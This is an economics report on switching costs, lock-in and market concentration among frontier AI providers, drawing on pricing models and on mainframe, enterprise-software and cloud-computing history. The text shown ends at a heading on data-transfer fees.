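# Switching costs and market concentration among frontier AI providers

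## What are switching costs, and how do businesses buy frontier AI?

A switching cost is the money, time or data a customer loses, or the risk it takes on, by moving from one provider to another. Economists have studied switching costs since the 1980s, in markets such as bank accounts and car insurance. They also arise in frontier AI, meaning models at or near the best capability on sale at a given time, because businesses build software, working habits and records around these models. Only a few companies develop them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If their customers find it hard to leave, these companies could keep their lead for reasons other than the quality of what they sell. Customers, developers and governments also have some power to make an AI system safer by threatening or imposing a loss, which this report calls safety leverage, and customers have less of it when they cannot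 leave.

According to Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, switching costs arise because a buyer has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Suppose a company pays provider A $100,000 a year, and provider B offers an equally good service for $80,000. Moving would take $30,000 of engineers' time, so the company would lose $10,000 over one year but gain $10,000 over two. If it plans only a year ahead, it will stay with A. This is lock-in, in which switching costs are high enough to keep a company with a provider it would otherwise leave. Lock-in is "seldom absolute", as Farrell and Klemperer (2006) put it in *Coordination and Lock-In*. If B cut its price to $60,000, the company would switch, because it would recover the cost of moving within a year.

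### The kinds of switching cost

Learning is probably the most familiar kind of switching cost. An accountant who has used one spreadsheet program for years will be slow in another for a while. The AI counterpart is a team that has learned to brief and correct one company's agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies might hold on to their customers, Narayanan and Kapur suggest that workers could build up these vendor-specific skills while losing the ability to do the task unaided. Both changes would make them more dependent on the vendor.

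Technical migration is the work of adapting software built for one provider's AI model to run on another's. An application sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). An application that uses the model as an agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, context and instructions. Narayanan and Kapur regard the cost of moving between APIs as minimal, because routing tools already let one application work with many providers. Moving a harness that engineers have spent months adjusting to one model's behavior is likely to take more work.

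Switching can also mean losing data. A business that leaves an AI provider may lose its assistant's persistent memory (the information about a user or organisation that the assistant keeps between conversations), old conversations, and the searchable indexes of documents that its staff uploaded. It may also lose the results of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples. A provider that keeps its model's parameters private also keeps the fine-tuned version, so a departing customer can take its examples but has to pay for the training again. Open-weight models are different because anyone with the hardware can download their parameters and run them. For memory, conversations and indexes, the size of the loss depends on portability, the ability to move data, settings or memory to another provider in usable form.

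Some switching costs exist only because of a contract. Klemperer's example is the airline frequent-flyer programme, which gives members a reason to avoid rival airlines until they have earned their free trip. In AI the equivalent is the spending commitment. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed that many customers could cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. It was also trying to move enterprise customers into multi-year deals that they could not cancel, which offered lower rates in exchange for a fixed minimum spend (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A customer halfway through such a deal owes the minimum even if it no longer wants the models. These commitments were still small relative to the whole business. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn,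 less than the $11.6 billion it took in during the second quarter alone (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

People also stay with a dentist they trust because a new one might be worse. Farrell and Klemperer treat this uncertainty about a new supplier as similar to switching costs, though with some complications. Narayanan and Kapur argue that when AI is used for writing or work that rests on judgement, buyers often cannot verify the quality of a model's contribution even after buying it, so they rely on reputation. A bank or hospital may also have formal reasons for caution, because its audit record (the logs, test results and approvals that document how staff checked an AI system and what the system did) covers the old model but not its replacement.

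Attachment to a model can discourage users from switching even when there are no practical barriers. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI reinstated because users who loved its manner protested its removal.

Farrell and Klemperer point out that a customer who has learned to use both A's and B's products can switch between them without having to learn again, whereas a transactional cost, such as closing one account and opening another, recurs with every switch. So a firm whose programmers already know two companies' coding agents can switch between them much more easily than a firm that has tried only one, but it would still have to transfer its assistant's memory each time. Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish costs that use up real resources, such as the labour spent retraining staff, from those that only shift money, such as a rebate that a customer forfeits to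 the seller by leaving.

Few researchers have measured switching costs directly, since they vary from customer to customer and do not appear in anyone's accounts. Farrell and Klemperer cite one estimate of 4.12 per cent of the loan for customers of Norwegian banks, and another of $3.43 per household for changing breakfast cereal, which was more than the price of any brand in the study. The cereal figure presumably includes a good deal of habit and taste, and the studies also assumed that consumers look no further ahead than the current purchase.

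### Network effects and plain preference

As the cereal example shows, a switching cost is easy to confuse with a preference for the product. A law firm that pays extra for a model because the model reads contracts more accurately would choose it even if switching were free, so the choice doesn't reflect a switching cost. When there is a switching cost, past purchases affect the current choice, so two otherwise identical firms facing the same offers today may choose differently because they bought from different sellers last year.

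Network effects can also keep customers in place, but they are distinct from switching costs. In Farrell and Klemperer's account, a switching cost arises when a buyer wants a series of its own purchases to work together, and a network effect arises when a user wants compatibility with other users. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, which is a direct network effect. The effect is indirect when a popular type of computer attracts more software, which benefits its owners. Either can occur alone. The only remaining customer of an obscure accounting package may face a painful move with no network effect, while someone choosing a first messaging app has a strong reason to pick the one their friends use, even though they haven't yet invested in any app.

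Narayanan and Kapur see little sign so far of strong network effects in AI. OpenAI's GPT store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, did not succeed, and they judge the plugins for Anthropic's Claude too thin to keep customers from switching. They think a provider could gain an advantage by training on its customers' data, which would improve the product for later customers, but most enterprises have been reluctant to allow this. For now, then, a business is tied to its AI provider mostly by its own investments.

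A buyer can also reduce its risk by multi-homing, which means using two or more providers at the same time. This costs more to set up because the buyer makes some of the same investments twice, but the buyer can then shift work between providers fairly cheaply.

### Four ways to buy

Frontier providers bill much of their business by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads or writes. According to IntuitionLabs, a million tokens is roughly 555,000 English words on recent Claude models and about 750,000 on earlier ones. The same document can therefore take about a third more tokens on one model than on another, so comparing only the price per token may mislead buyers.

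The simplest way to buy frontier AI is directly from the developer, through its API, and to pay by usage. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists one model at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, with both rates halved for requests run in batches. At the full rate, having the model read a 20,000-token contract and write a 1,000-token summary costs 2.5 cents. Anthropic also sells Managed Agents, which costs the usual token rates plus eight cents for each hour that a session runs. Customers of that service rely on Anthropic for more than the model, so they have more to replace if they leave.

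Businesses can get the same models through the cloud company that already rents them servers and storage. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers who buy the Claude Platform through Amazon see the charge as a single line on their Amazon bill. For three years, Microsoft had exclusive rights to resell OpenAI's latest models, so cloud customers who wanted them went to Microsoft (Bloomberg, *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity*, 2026). Microsoft gave up the exclusivity in April 2026, and the next day Amazon and OpenAI announced that the models would be available on Amazon's cloud (Axios, *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*, 2026). OpenAI can now serve customers of any cloud provider.

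This made it easier for companies whose data sits with Amazon to switch between models. They no longer need a second cloud supplier to use OpenAI's models, and they can try Claude and OpenAI's GPT models under one account. But it may well tie them more closely to Amazon. The cloud companies are also not neutral resellers, since Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic while reselling its models, as Rijo notes.

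A per-seat subscription works more like office software. The customer pays a fixed monthly fee for each employee, who then uses a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic charged $20 per person per month for a standard seat on its Team plan with annual billing, and $25 with monthly billing. Annual billing creates a small contractual switching cost, since a customer who leaves partway through the year has already paid for the rest of it. The plan also connected Claude to a company's Microsoft 365 and Slack accounts and searched across its documents, conveniences that staff tend to miss after a switch.

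Finally, a business may get frontier AI inside a product bought for other reasons. Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant into Microsoft 365, and Google puts its Gemini models into Google Workspace. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology under the April agreement, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft*, so a firm can use OpenAI's models without dealing with OpenAI. The switching cost in these cases is that of leaving the office suite. Narayanan and Kapur add that bundled AI seems free to the customer, which makes it hard for a company selling only an assistant to compete on price.

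The mix differs between developers. Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises paying for what they used. ChatGPT, by contrast, has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to push customers from bare API access to products and agents embedded in daily work, because those are harder to replace. They also give reasons this forecast may not fully hold. Experienced corporate buyers will ask for portability before they sign, and open standards could keep the software that coordinates agents easy to swap.

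### The sellers, and how to measure concentration

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of them, all American or Chinese, had a model that offered the best performance available at its price, up from two about three years earlier. Narayanan and Kapur name only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as having managed to stay at the frontier, by which they mean the best performance at any price. The OECD's count of eight also includes developers whose cheap models beat other cheap models. A firm that sorts customer emails can choose from this wider group, while a firm that wants the most capable coding agent has fewer options.

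The standard measure of how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, its HHI is the sum of the squared shares, 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm has half the sales but contributes about two-thirds of the total. A monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities generally regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024).

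The result depends on which firms the analyst counts as part of the market. If the analyst adds four small sellers of open-weight models with 5 per cent each, the three large firms' shares fall to 40, 24 and 16 per cent and the HHI falls to 2,532, although no firm's sales have changed. The index also doesn't show why firms have the shares they do. An HHI of 3,800 could describe a market where customers could easily switch but like what they have, or one where they want to leave but switching costs prevent them.

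In the second market, a firm's installed base, meaning its existing customers, has value apart from the merits of its product. The firm may charge these customers more because leaving would cost them something, a practice called harvesting, or it may improve its models more slowly than it otherwise would. Frontier AI is hard to place in either market because customers can end many contracts at short notice, but a growing number of products are deeply built into their daily work. It is therefore unclear whether a developer could keep its customers after rivals offer something better or cheaper.

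## When do switching costs raise prices and keep rivals out?

A seller can charge customers more when it is costly for them to leave. Rivals therefore compete harder for customers who haven't chosen yet, and low initial prices may offset some of what those customers pay once they are locked in. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what buyers foresee and on how many customers a newcomer needs to survive.

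### A two-year example

Farrell and Klemperer start with a market in which sellers cannot commit to future prices. Suppose two identical sellers, A and B, each have a cost of $6 per unit, this year and next. A buyer needs one unit a year, and switching sellers would cost the buyer $3. Everyone values a dollar next year as much as a dollar now.

If the buyer chose A in the first year, B can offer to sell at its cost of $6 in the second, but the $3 switching cost brings the buyer's total to $9. A can therefore charge $9 (strictly, a cent less) and make a profit of $3. Both sellers can foresee this, so in the first year each is willing to lose up to $3 to win the customer, and competition pushes the price down to $3. Over two years the buyer pays $3 + $9 = $12, which is what the two units cost to supply and what the buyer would have paid if switching were free.

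In general, the first-year price is c₁ − s and the second-year price is c₂ + s, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of supply in each year and s is the switching cost, so s cancels out of the two-year total. This is bargain-then-harvest pricing. An observer who saw only the second year, when the seller charges 50 per cent above cost and the customer never leaves, might wrongly conclude that competition had failed, and one who saw only the first year might wrongly suspect the sellers of trying to ruin each other.

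### When the early bargain falls short

In this example it makes no difference whether the buyer thinks ahead, because identical sellers will charge the same price in the second year. It does matter if A's second-year cost falls to $4 while B's stays at $6. A's customers could only switch to B, so A can still charge them $9, for a profit of $5. B's customers could switch to A, so B can charge only $7, for a profit of $1, and would lose money overall if it charged less than $5 in the first year. A short-sighted buyer accepts an offer from A of just under $5 and pays about $14 over the two years. A far-sighted buyer sees that buying from B would cost $5 + $7 = $12 in total, so A has to cut its first-year price to $3 to match it. The short-sighted buyer therefore pays A about $2 more than the far-sighted buyer does.

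There is also a limit to how much sellers will discount the first year. If the switching cost were $8, the second-year price would be $14 and the first-year price would have to be minus $2 to offset it. Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract people who never buy again, so sellers may not go that far. If the first-year price stops at zero, the buyer pays $14 in total, $2 more than with the full discount, and the sellers keep that $2 or spend it on marketing. Sellers can also profit from locked-in buyers by letting quality slip, which a contract that fixes only the price does not prevent. For a model provider, that might mean slower answers or tighter usage limits at the same monthly fee.

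There is good evidence on how much sellers can earn from customers who don't act. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large American payment card network to study what happens when a subscriber's card expires or goes missing. The subscriber usually has to give the seller the new card's details, so a subscription that would have renewed by itself needs a decision. Cancellations jumped in the month the card was replaced for all ten services studied, including entertainment, security and newspapers.

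Einav and colleagues then estimated how much sooner the same people would have cancelled without inertia. One version of their model assumes that subscribers mostly forget, and gives them an average 18 per cent chance of making an active decision in an ordinary month. In this version, inertia raised sellers' revenue by 87 per cent on average, ranging from 14 per cent to more than 200 per cent across the ten services. The other version assumes that subscribers pay attention but find cancelling burdensome, and the average increase is 120 per cent. The researchers could not separate the two explanations with their data, but they suspect that forgetting matters more. They also estimated that making subscribers choose actively every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

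These figures treat who signed up and what they paid as fixed, so they don't show whether sellers gave some of the money back through cheap introductory offers, as they do in the two-year example. The data end in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The figures probably apply better to monthly AI subscriptions than to API sales, where a customer who stops sending requests usually stops paying.

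### Longer horizons and a single price

The two-year example exaggerates how much sellers can overcharge locked-in customers, because it ends so soon. Farrell and Klemperer also describe a market with no end date, which equally efficient new sellers can enter every year. Suppose that 90 per cent of customers remain in the market from one year to the next and that sellers value next year's dollar at 90 cents. With the same costs as before, newcomers charge $3.57 and established sellers charge $6.57, so a locked-in customer overpays by 57 cents a year. Established sellers cannot charge more because newcomers offer a deep discount to anyone who switches. Discounted and added up over a customer's expected time in the market, the 57 cents a year comes to exactly $3.

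Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos reached a similar result for a single incumbent that faces new entrants every year. If all customers have the same switching cost, the incumbent earns the same total profit over many years as it would if there were only one year. For example, if it has 100 customers who each have a $3 switching cost, its installed base is worth $300 in total, rather than $300 a year. This result depends on a steady supply of capable entrants, which frontier AI may not have.

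In some markets the seller cannot tell old customers from new ones, or chooses not to treat them differently. A published API price applies equally to a company that built its product on the model two years ago and to one that signed up this morning. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, studied two sellers in this position, with new customers arriving and some old ones leaving in every period. Each seller's price follows the rule

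p = c + a + bσ + e(c′ − c)

where c is its own cost, c′ is its rival's cost, σ is the share of customers it served in the previous period, and a, b and e are positive constants. Because b is positive, the seller with more customers charges more. It has more people to harvest and loses more by cutting its price to attract new ones. It then wins fewer of the new customers, and more than half of the gap between its share and its long-run share closes each period. A firm that starts with 80 per cent of a market that two firms will eventually split evenly is below 65 per cent one period later.

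Beggs and Klemperer nevertheless found that prices and profits are higher than they would be without switching costs. Part of the reason is that a seller gains when its rival has many customers, because a rival busy harvesting competes less hard. Buyers' expectations matter too. A buyer who expects to be stuck with a seller cares about next year's price as well as this year's, and may realise that a seller that wins many customers today will be tempted to raise its price tomorrow. A price cut is then less attractive to that buyer than it would be if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs lower prices only when buyers believe a cut will outlast their own current tastes, for instance because the seller has bound itself to one price forever. Evidence from telephone companies fits the general prediction, since AT&T and MCI cut their toll-free prices in response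 to number portability, as Viard found in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*

### How modest switching costs can lower prices

Research in the 2000s challenged the conventional view. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) modeled competition over time between differentiated brands whose customers sometimes switch. They calibrated the model with data on frequently bought groceries, including refrigerated orange juice and margarine, and treated shoppers' tendency to stay with the brand they last bought as a psychological switching cost. In the model, average prices first fall and then rise as the switching cost grows. For several of the products, the estimated cost was in the range where it lowers prices.

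*Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* (Cabral, 2012) uses a theoretical model to explain why this happens. In the model, two sellers compete repeatedly for a buyer whose preference between their products changes from one period to the next. Each seller can quote one price to its own customers and another to its rival's.

Suppose that the buyer's preference is equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 in favour of one product and $50 in favour of the other. When switching is free, both prices are $50 above cost under Cabral's formulas. If switching costs $30 and the sellers think only about the current sale, the current supplier raises its margin to $60 and the outsider cuts its margin to $40. The buyer stays 60 per cent of the time, so the average margin is $52. Harvesting hardly changes the average because the outsider's cut is as large as the supplier's increase.

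If the sellers also care about the future, winning this sale is worth more, since the winner will be the current supplier next time. Both of them then lower their prices by the same amount. When they give next period's profit a quarter of the weight of today's, each takes off another $5 and the average margin falls to $47. These are the average margins for different switching costs and different levels of patience:

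| Switching cost | Sellers ignore the future | Next period counts for a quarter | Next period counts for a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $30 | $52 | $47 | $42 |
| $120 | $82 | $62 | $42 |

At a switching cost of $120, the buyer stays 90 per cent of the time, so the average price is close to the current supplier's price, which is high unless the sellers are patient. Cabral also proved that if sellers value the future almost as much as the present, raising the switching cost lowers the average price, however high the switching cost already is.

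The results in this table depend heavily on the sellers being equally good. If one seller's product is instead worth $100 more to the average buyer, the next period counts half as much as the current one, and buyers don't look ahead, the same $30 switching cost raises the average margin from about $72 to $79. The better seller makes most of the sales with or without the switching cost, so its higher price affects the average much more than the outsider's discount does. In *Dynamic Pricing in Customer Markets with Switching Costs* (2016), Cabral concluded that switching costs make competitive markets more competitive and uncompetitive markets less so. In *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* (2015), Fabra and García similarly found that when sellers charge everyone the same price, switching costs raise prices while market shares are very unequal and lower them in the long run as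 the shares even out.

The number of rivals also matters. Farrell and Klemperer describe models in which sellers pay their rivals' customers to switch. With only two sellers, a customer who leaves can go to only one other seller, which can keep some profit. With three or more sellers of similar products, at least two compete for each customer who leaves, and their competing offers eliminate that profit. Frontier AI has three leading developers, so it just meets this condition, at least for work that all three developers' models do about equally well.

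I would be cautious about applying the grocery results to businesses that buy AI. A shopper who changes margarine brands loses a little comfort, while a company that moves an agent to another model may lose months of engineers' work, which puts it closer to the bottom row of the table. Firms can also become less patient when they need cash. Farrell and Klemperer cite research by Chevalier and Scharfstein, who found that the American supermarket chains under the most financial pressure raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. Short-term lenders care little about next year's customers, and a developer running low on cash might act the same way.

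In Cabral's model, a small switching cost always reduces the combined gains of buyers and sellers, even when it lowers prices, because buyers either bear the cost of switching or stay with a product they like less. Sellers may still create such costs, because a seller that makes its own product slightly harder to leave earns more while its rival earns less. If both do it, both earn less than if neither had. A provider may therefore add features that tie customers to it even though the industry would earn more without them.

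### Why small entrants get in

An incumbent that charges everyone the same price makes it easier for rivals to enter. Suppose it has 100 locked-in customers with a switching cost of $3 each, its unit cost is $6, and 20 new buyers arrive this year. An entrant with a unit cost of $7 offers to sell at $8. The incumbent can match that price, serve all 120 customers and earn $240, or it can charge just under $11, keep only its 100 existing customers and earn about $500. It therefore gives up the new buyers, and the entrant wins them despite its higher unit cost.

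*Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988) models a market with a new generation of buyers in each period. The firm with attached customers usually concentrates on them and leaves the new buyers to its rival, even when there are economies of scale or network effects. Switching costs therefore encourage entry, including some that wastes resources.

The entrant's opportunity disappears if the incumbent can offer new buyers a lower price. In the example, it could sell to them at just under $7, the entrant's cost, while still charging its existing customers nearly $10. AI providers could do this with introductory credits or individually negotiated discounts. In the drug industry, NAPP sold to British hospitals at less than a tenth of the price in the follow-on market outside them. According to Farrell and Klemperer, the UK's Office of Fair Trading found in 2001 that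 newcomers had great difficulty entering the hospital business. The regulator responded by limiting the follow-on price to five times the hospital price.

### Why large entrants stay out

Now suppose the entrant has better technology and a large fixed cost, as a company training a frontier model would. Its unit cost is $5, its fixed cost is $450 a year, and the incumbent keeps charging $9. Without switching costs, the entrant could win all 120 customers at just under $9, earn about $4 on each and make a profit of about $30 a year. With a switching cost of $3, it has to charge less than $6 to attract them, so it earns about $1 on each and loses about $330 in the first year. Even if it kept them all and raised its price to $9 afterwards, it would make $30 a year and need 11 years to recover that loss.

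The entrant could instead sell only to new buyers. If 20 buyers enter the market and 20 customers leave it each year, the entrant would not reach the 113 customers it needs to cover its fixed cost until its sixteenth year.

Some of this obstacle reflects a real cost to society, because switching takes time and money. But the entrant's $3 discount also goes to the 20 new buyers, who have no switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that entry on this scale is hard, and often harder than it should be. The customers who do switch also tend to be the less loyal ones, who are worth less. New buyers may also hesitate to depend on a supplier that will close if it stays small.

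An incumbent can make entry even harder by cutting prices before a rival arrives, so that too few unattached customers are left to support the rival. Klemperer (1987), in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, showed that a small customer base can also keep rivals out. An incumbent with few locked-in customers to charge high prices has little to lose from a price war, and a potential entrant knows that it will fight. An incumbent that fears entry may therefore set its price either lower or higher than it otherwise would.

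Contracts can have the same effect without any technical barrier. A customer may lose nothing by signing an exclusive deal if it expects many others to sign, since a new seller won't reach the scale it needs anyway. The incumbent then has to pay customers very little to accept the terms. With a termination fee, an entrant can instead still win the customer, but it has to cover the fee, so part of its advantage goes to the incumbent. The multi-year minimum commitments that Anthropic has been seeking from enterprises could work in a similar way if they became common.

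Entry is also harder when customers want to buy several products from one supplier, because a newcomer may have to offer the whole range at once. Bundling AI assistants with office software can have this effect.

### Conditions for entrenchment

Harvesting on its own tends to weaken a leading firm, because the firm with the highest price wins the fewest new customers. The leader stays ahead only if something, such as economies of scale, prevents its rivals from growing by winning those customers. If the larger firm has lower unit costs, it may undercut smaller rivals even though it has more customers to harvest. Farrell and Klemperer note that a small early lead can then grow into complete dominance.

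The UK Competition Commission relied on a similar argument in July 2001, when it blocked a merger between the banks Lloyds TSB and Abbey National. Abbey National had only 5 per cent of the personal banking market. The Commission reasoned that switching costs and scale economies made it very hard for new banks to enter, and that small banks tend to compete more aggressively than large ones. Losing even a small competitor would therefore harm competition more than one would expect from its market share.

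Entrenchment is most likely when a newcomer cannot cover its fixed costs by selling only to uncommitted buyers and the incumbents can offer those same buyers special terms. A clear lead in quality makes it more likely, because the leader can charge its existing customers more without losing many of them. Fast growth makes it less likely. If 113 new buyers arrived each year, the efficient entrant in the example could cover its costs in the first year without persuading any customer to switch. With the example's 20 a year, it would need investors willing to fund 15 years of losses.

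## What happened with lock-in in enterprise software and cloud computing?

Whether such an entrant survives depends partly on how often established customers reconsider their supplier. Business computing offers about sixty years of evidence on this, from the mainframes of the 1960s to the cloud services that now run AI models.

### Mainframe computers

Governments and big companies used mainframes, which are large central computers, for payrolls, stock records and accounts. Programs written for one maker's machines generally would not run on another's, so an office that changed maker had to convert its software and retrain its staff. In *Did Installed Base Given an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, Greenstein (1993) used the purchases of US federal agencies to test whether these switching costs helped the existing supplier.

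An earlier version, *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (1990), presents the data in full. Greenstein compared successive inventories of the government's computers to see when each office acquired a new system, and found 2,282 acquisitions between 1972 and 1983. The data exclude machines designed specially for government, so they cover much the same products that private companies bought.

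Federal offices did not behave like private companies. In industry surveys, about 90 per cent of IBM's customers who bought again chose IBM, compared with 60 to 80 per cent for other makers. Among federal offices with a single supplier, IBM kept only 56 per cent, while Honeywell kept 84 per cent and Univac 73 per cent. The number of IBM systems in federal offices fell from 1,205 in 1971 to 661 in 1983.

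Many people in the industry blamed politics. Under a 1965 law sponsored by Congressman Jack Brooks, a central agency supervised federal computer purchases, and Brooks reportedly scrutinised orders from IBM more closely than others. The agency also gave little weight to the cost of converting software, which would have helped any vendor trying to replace the existing one.

Greenstein suspected a compatibility gap in IBM's own product range. Customers with a System/360, introduced in 1964, could move their programs to its successor, the 370, but customers with the older 1400 series could not do so easily. IBM offered a program that made a 360 imitate a 1400, but government auditors advised agencies to redesign their systems instead, because imitation made poor use of the new hardware. An office with a 1400 therefore faced a conversion whichever company it bought from.

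To separate incumbency from fit, Greenstein estimated the probability that an office would choose each of the five largest makers:

P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ), where uⱼ = a + βXⱼ + δⱼZ

X describes the office's history with maker j, including whether the office already had one of j's systems, how old the newest was and how much the office had spent with j. Z describes the office's needs, such as the size of the machine and whether it would do one specialised job. If offices that wanted very large machines kept returning to Control Data because it built good ones, δ would reflect that preference and β would not.

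In the main sample of 559 purchases, already having a maker's system strongly predicted buying from that maker again. The amount an office had spent mostly made no difference, which suggests that the important switching costs were one-off, such as learning an operating system. The estimates imply that a two-year-old system from a maker other than IBM raised that maker's odds against any given rival about twelvefold. An IBM 360 or 370 of the same age raised IBM's odds about eightfold, and an older IBM machine gave IBM roughly no advantage. IBM's federal losses therefore came largely from offices that had to convert anyway.

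Greenstein acknowledged that loyalty in these data could still reflect satisfaction that the model missed. Comparing two groups of IBM customers under the same purchasing rules reduces that problem, but offices that bought a 360 may have liked IBM more to begin with. The study is good evidence that incompatibility causes vendors to lose customers, but it does not estimate the cost of switching. In *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, Greenstein (1995) noted that no careful research had tested the common belief that this cost was prohibitive.

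The federal rules also raised a question that any large buyer faces, which is whether to count conversion costs when comparing bids. Suppose the current supplier bids $1.2 million, a rival bids $1 million and conversion would cost $300,000. Switching would cost $100,000 more in total, so a buyer that counts conversion stays with the current supplier. A buyer that ignores conversion would switch and waste the $100,000, but a current supplier that knows this has to bid below $1 million to keep the work. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1989) analysed this trade-off after agencies complained about the rules, and found the arguments for counting conversion costs insufficient.

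IBM's hold on customers with 360s and their successors lasted into the early 1990s. Since the 1970s, customers had been able to leave IBM and keep their programs by buying Amdahl machines, which ran IBM's software, although federal offices had only ten Amdahl systems in 1983. The larger change was the spread of networks of smaller computers, for which customers could buy hardware, software and networking from different companies. Customers put new applications on these networks, and IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. Many of the old programs never moved, and IBM still sells mainframes that run them.

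### Databases and business-management software

Oracle became one of the largest software companies by selling databases, and SAP by selling enterprise resource planning systems, which record a company's orders, stock, wages and accounts in one place. When a company replaces either, copying the data out is usually the easy part. Customers write programs in Oracle's own language that run inside its database, and they adjust SAP's software to the way they work. The new system has to do the work of these programs and adjustments from its first day, because a fault can stop invoices or wages.

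The German supermarket chain Lidl gave up on a new SAP system in 2018, after seven years and a reported €500 million, and went back to its old one. One difficulty was that Lidl valued its stock at purchase prices, while SAP's standard software used retail prices. Lidl was moving to SAP, but a company leaving SAP would face the same kind of work.

Amazon announced in October 2019 that its consumer business had moved 75 petabytes of data out of nearly 7,500 Oracle databases, a project involving more than 100 teams. It said the move cut its database costs by over 60 per cent, even compared with a heavily discounted Oracle price. Some applications from other suppliers stayed on Oracle because they depended closely on it. Amazon sells competing databases, so it had a commercial reason to complete the move and publicise it. Few Oracle customers have that motive or as many engineers.

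Support fees are the clearest sign of harvesting in this industry. Oracle has typically charged 22 per cent of the licence price each year for updates and technical help, so a customer pays the licence price again about every four and a half years. In the year to May 2012, Oracle reported revenue of $16.2 billion from software support and $9.9 billion from new licences. Support cost $1.2 billion to provide, leaving a margin of about 92 per cent. That cost excludes the research that produced the updates, but even if all of Oracle's $4.5 billion research budget were counted as a support cost, the margin would still be about 65 per cent.

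Such margins don't prove that customers overpaid in total. Large buyers often negotiate deep discounts on new licences, which fits the bargain-then-harvest pattern. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, which would raise margins even without lock-in. Narayanan and Kapur put enterprise software's gross margins at 75 per cent or more over several decades, and attribute them to lock-in, low copying costs and the long life of the product.

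SAP found a limit to what it could charge. In 2008 it announced that it would raise its support fee in stages from 17 to 22 per cent of the licence value. Its user groups protested, and in January 2010 it brought back a cheaper plan at 18 per cent. Few of those customers could credibly threaten to replace SAP quickly, so their influence probably came from acting together and from SAP's hope of selling them new products.

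A supplier can also use the end of support to make customers upgrade. SAP introduced a new generation of its system, S/4HANA, in 2015. It runs only on SAP's own database, so companies running SAP on Oracle's database had to change databases to upgrade. SAP had planned to end normal support for the old system in 2025, but in 2020 it moved the date to 2027 and offered support until 2030 to customers who paid extra. As with IBM's 1400 series, a forced conversion gives customers a reason to look at rivals. However, a company moving to S/4HANA can keep much of its data structure and its staff's knowledge of SAP, and it would lose more of both by switching to a rival.

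Customers can sometimes drop a vendor's support contract and keep using its software. Rimini Street maintains Oracle and SAP systems for about half the vendor's fee. Oracle sued it in 2010, and the two companies settled in 2025. In September 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether SAP had made it too difficult for customers to leave its support, including by charging fees to those who later wanted to return.

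Database lock-in has lasted for more than thirty years, even though SQL, the language for querying databases, became an international standard in the 1980s. Each vendor added its own features, and programs that used them were hard to move to another vendor's database. Free databases such as PostgreSQL and databases rented from cloud companies have mostly competed for new applications, while the older systems stayed where they were, as with mainframes.

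### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out servers, storage and managed services, such as databases that they run themselves. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the cloud market from October 2023 to July 2025.

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic infrastructure, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Less than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. Using several providers was more common than switching, especially among large customers, but most customers who did so still spent most of their money with one provider.

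Customers may switch rarely because they are satisfied, and they told the CMA that the leading providers offered quality and innovation. The CMA found that some prices had risen while others had fallen. But it also found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, and that many customers thought the costs of moving outweighed the benefits. The CMA did not measure an overcharge, but it estimated as an illustration that if prices were 5 per cent above those of a well-functioning market, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

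The CMA looked at cloud providers' capacity and at where new customers were going, and concluded that the two leaders would probably keep their positions even though the market was growing quickly. Spending rose by nearly 30 per cent a year from 2020, so nearly two-thirds of the 2024 total was new since then. In the simple model of entry, that much new business gives rivals room to grow. But a newcomer needs data centres before it can sell anything, larger providers have lower average costs, and customers prefer a supplier with a wide range of services.

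#### Data-transfer fees

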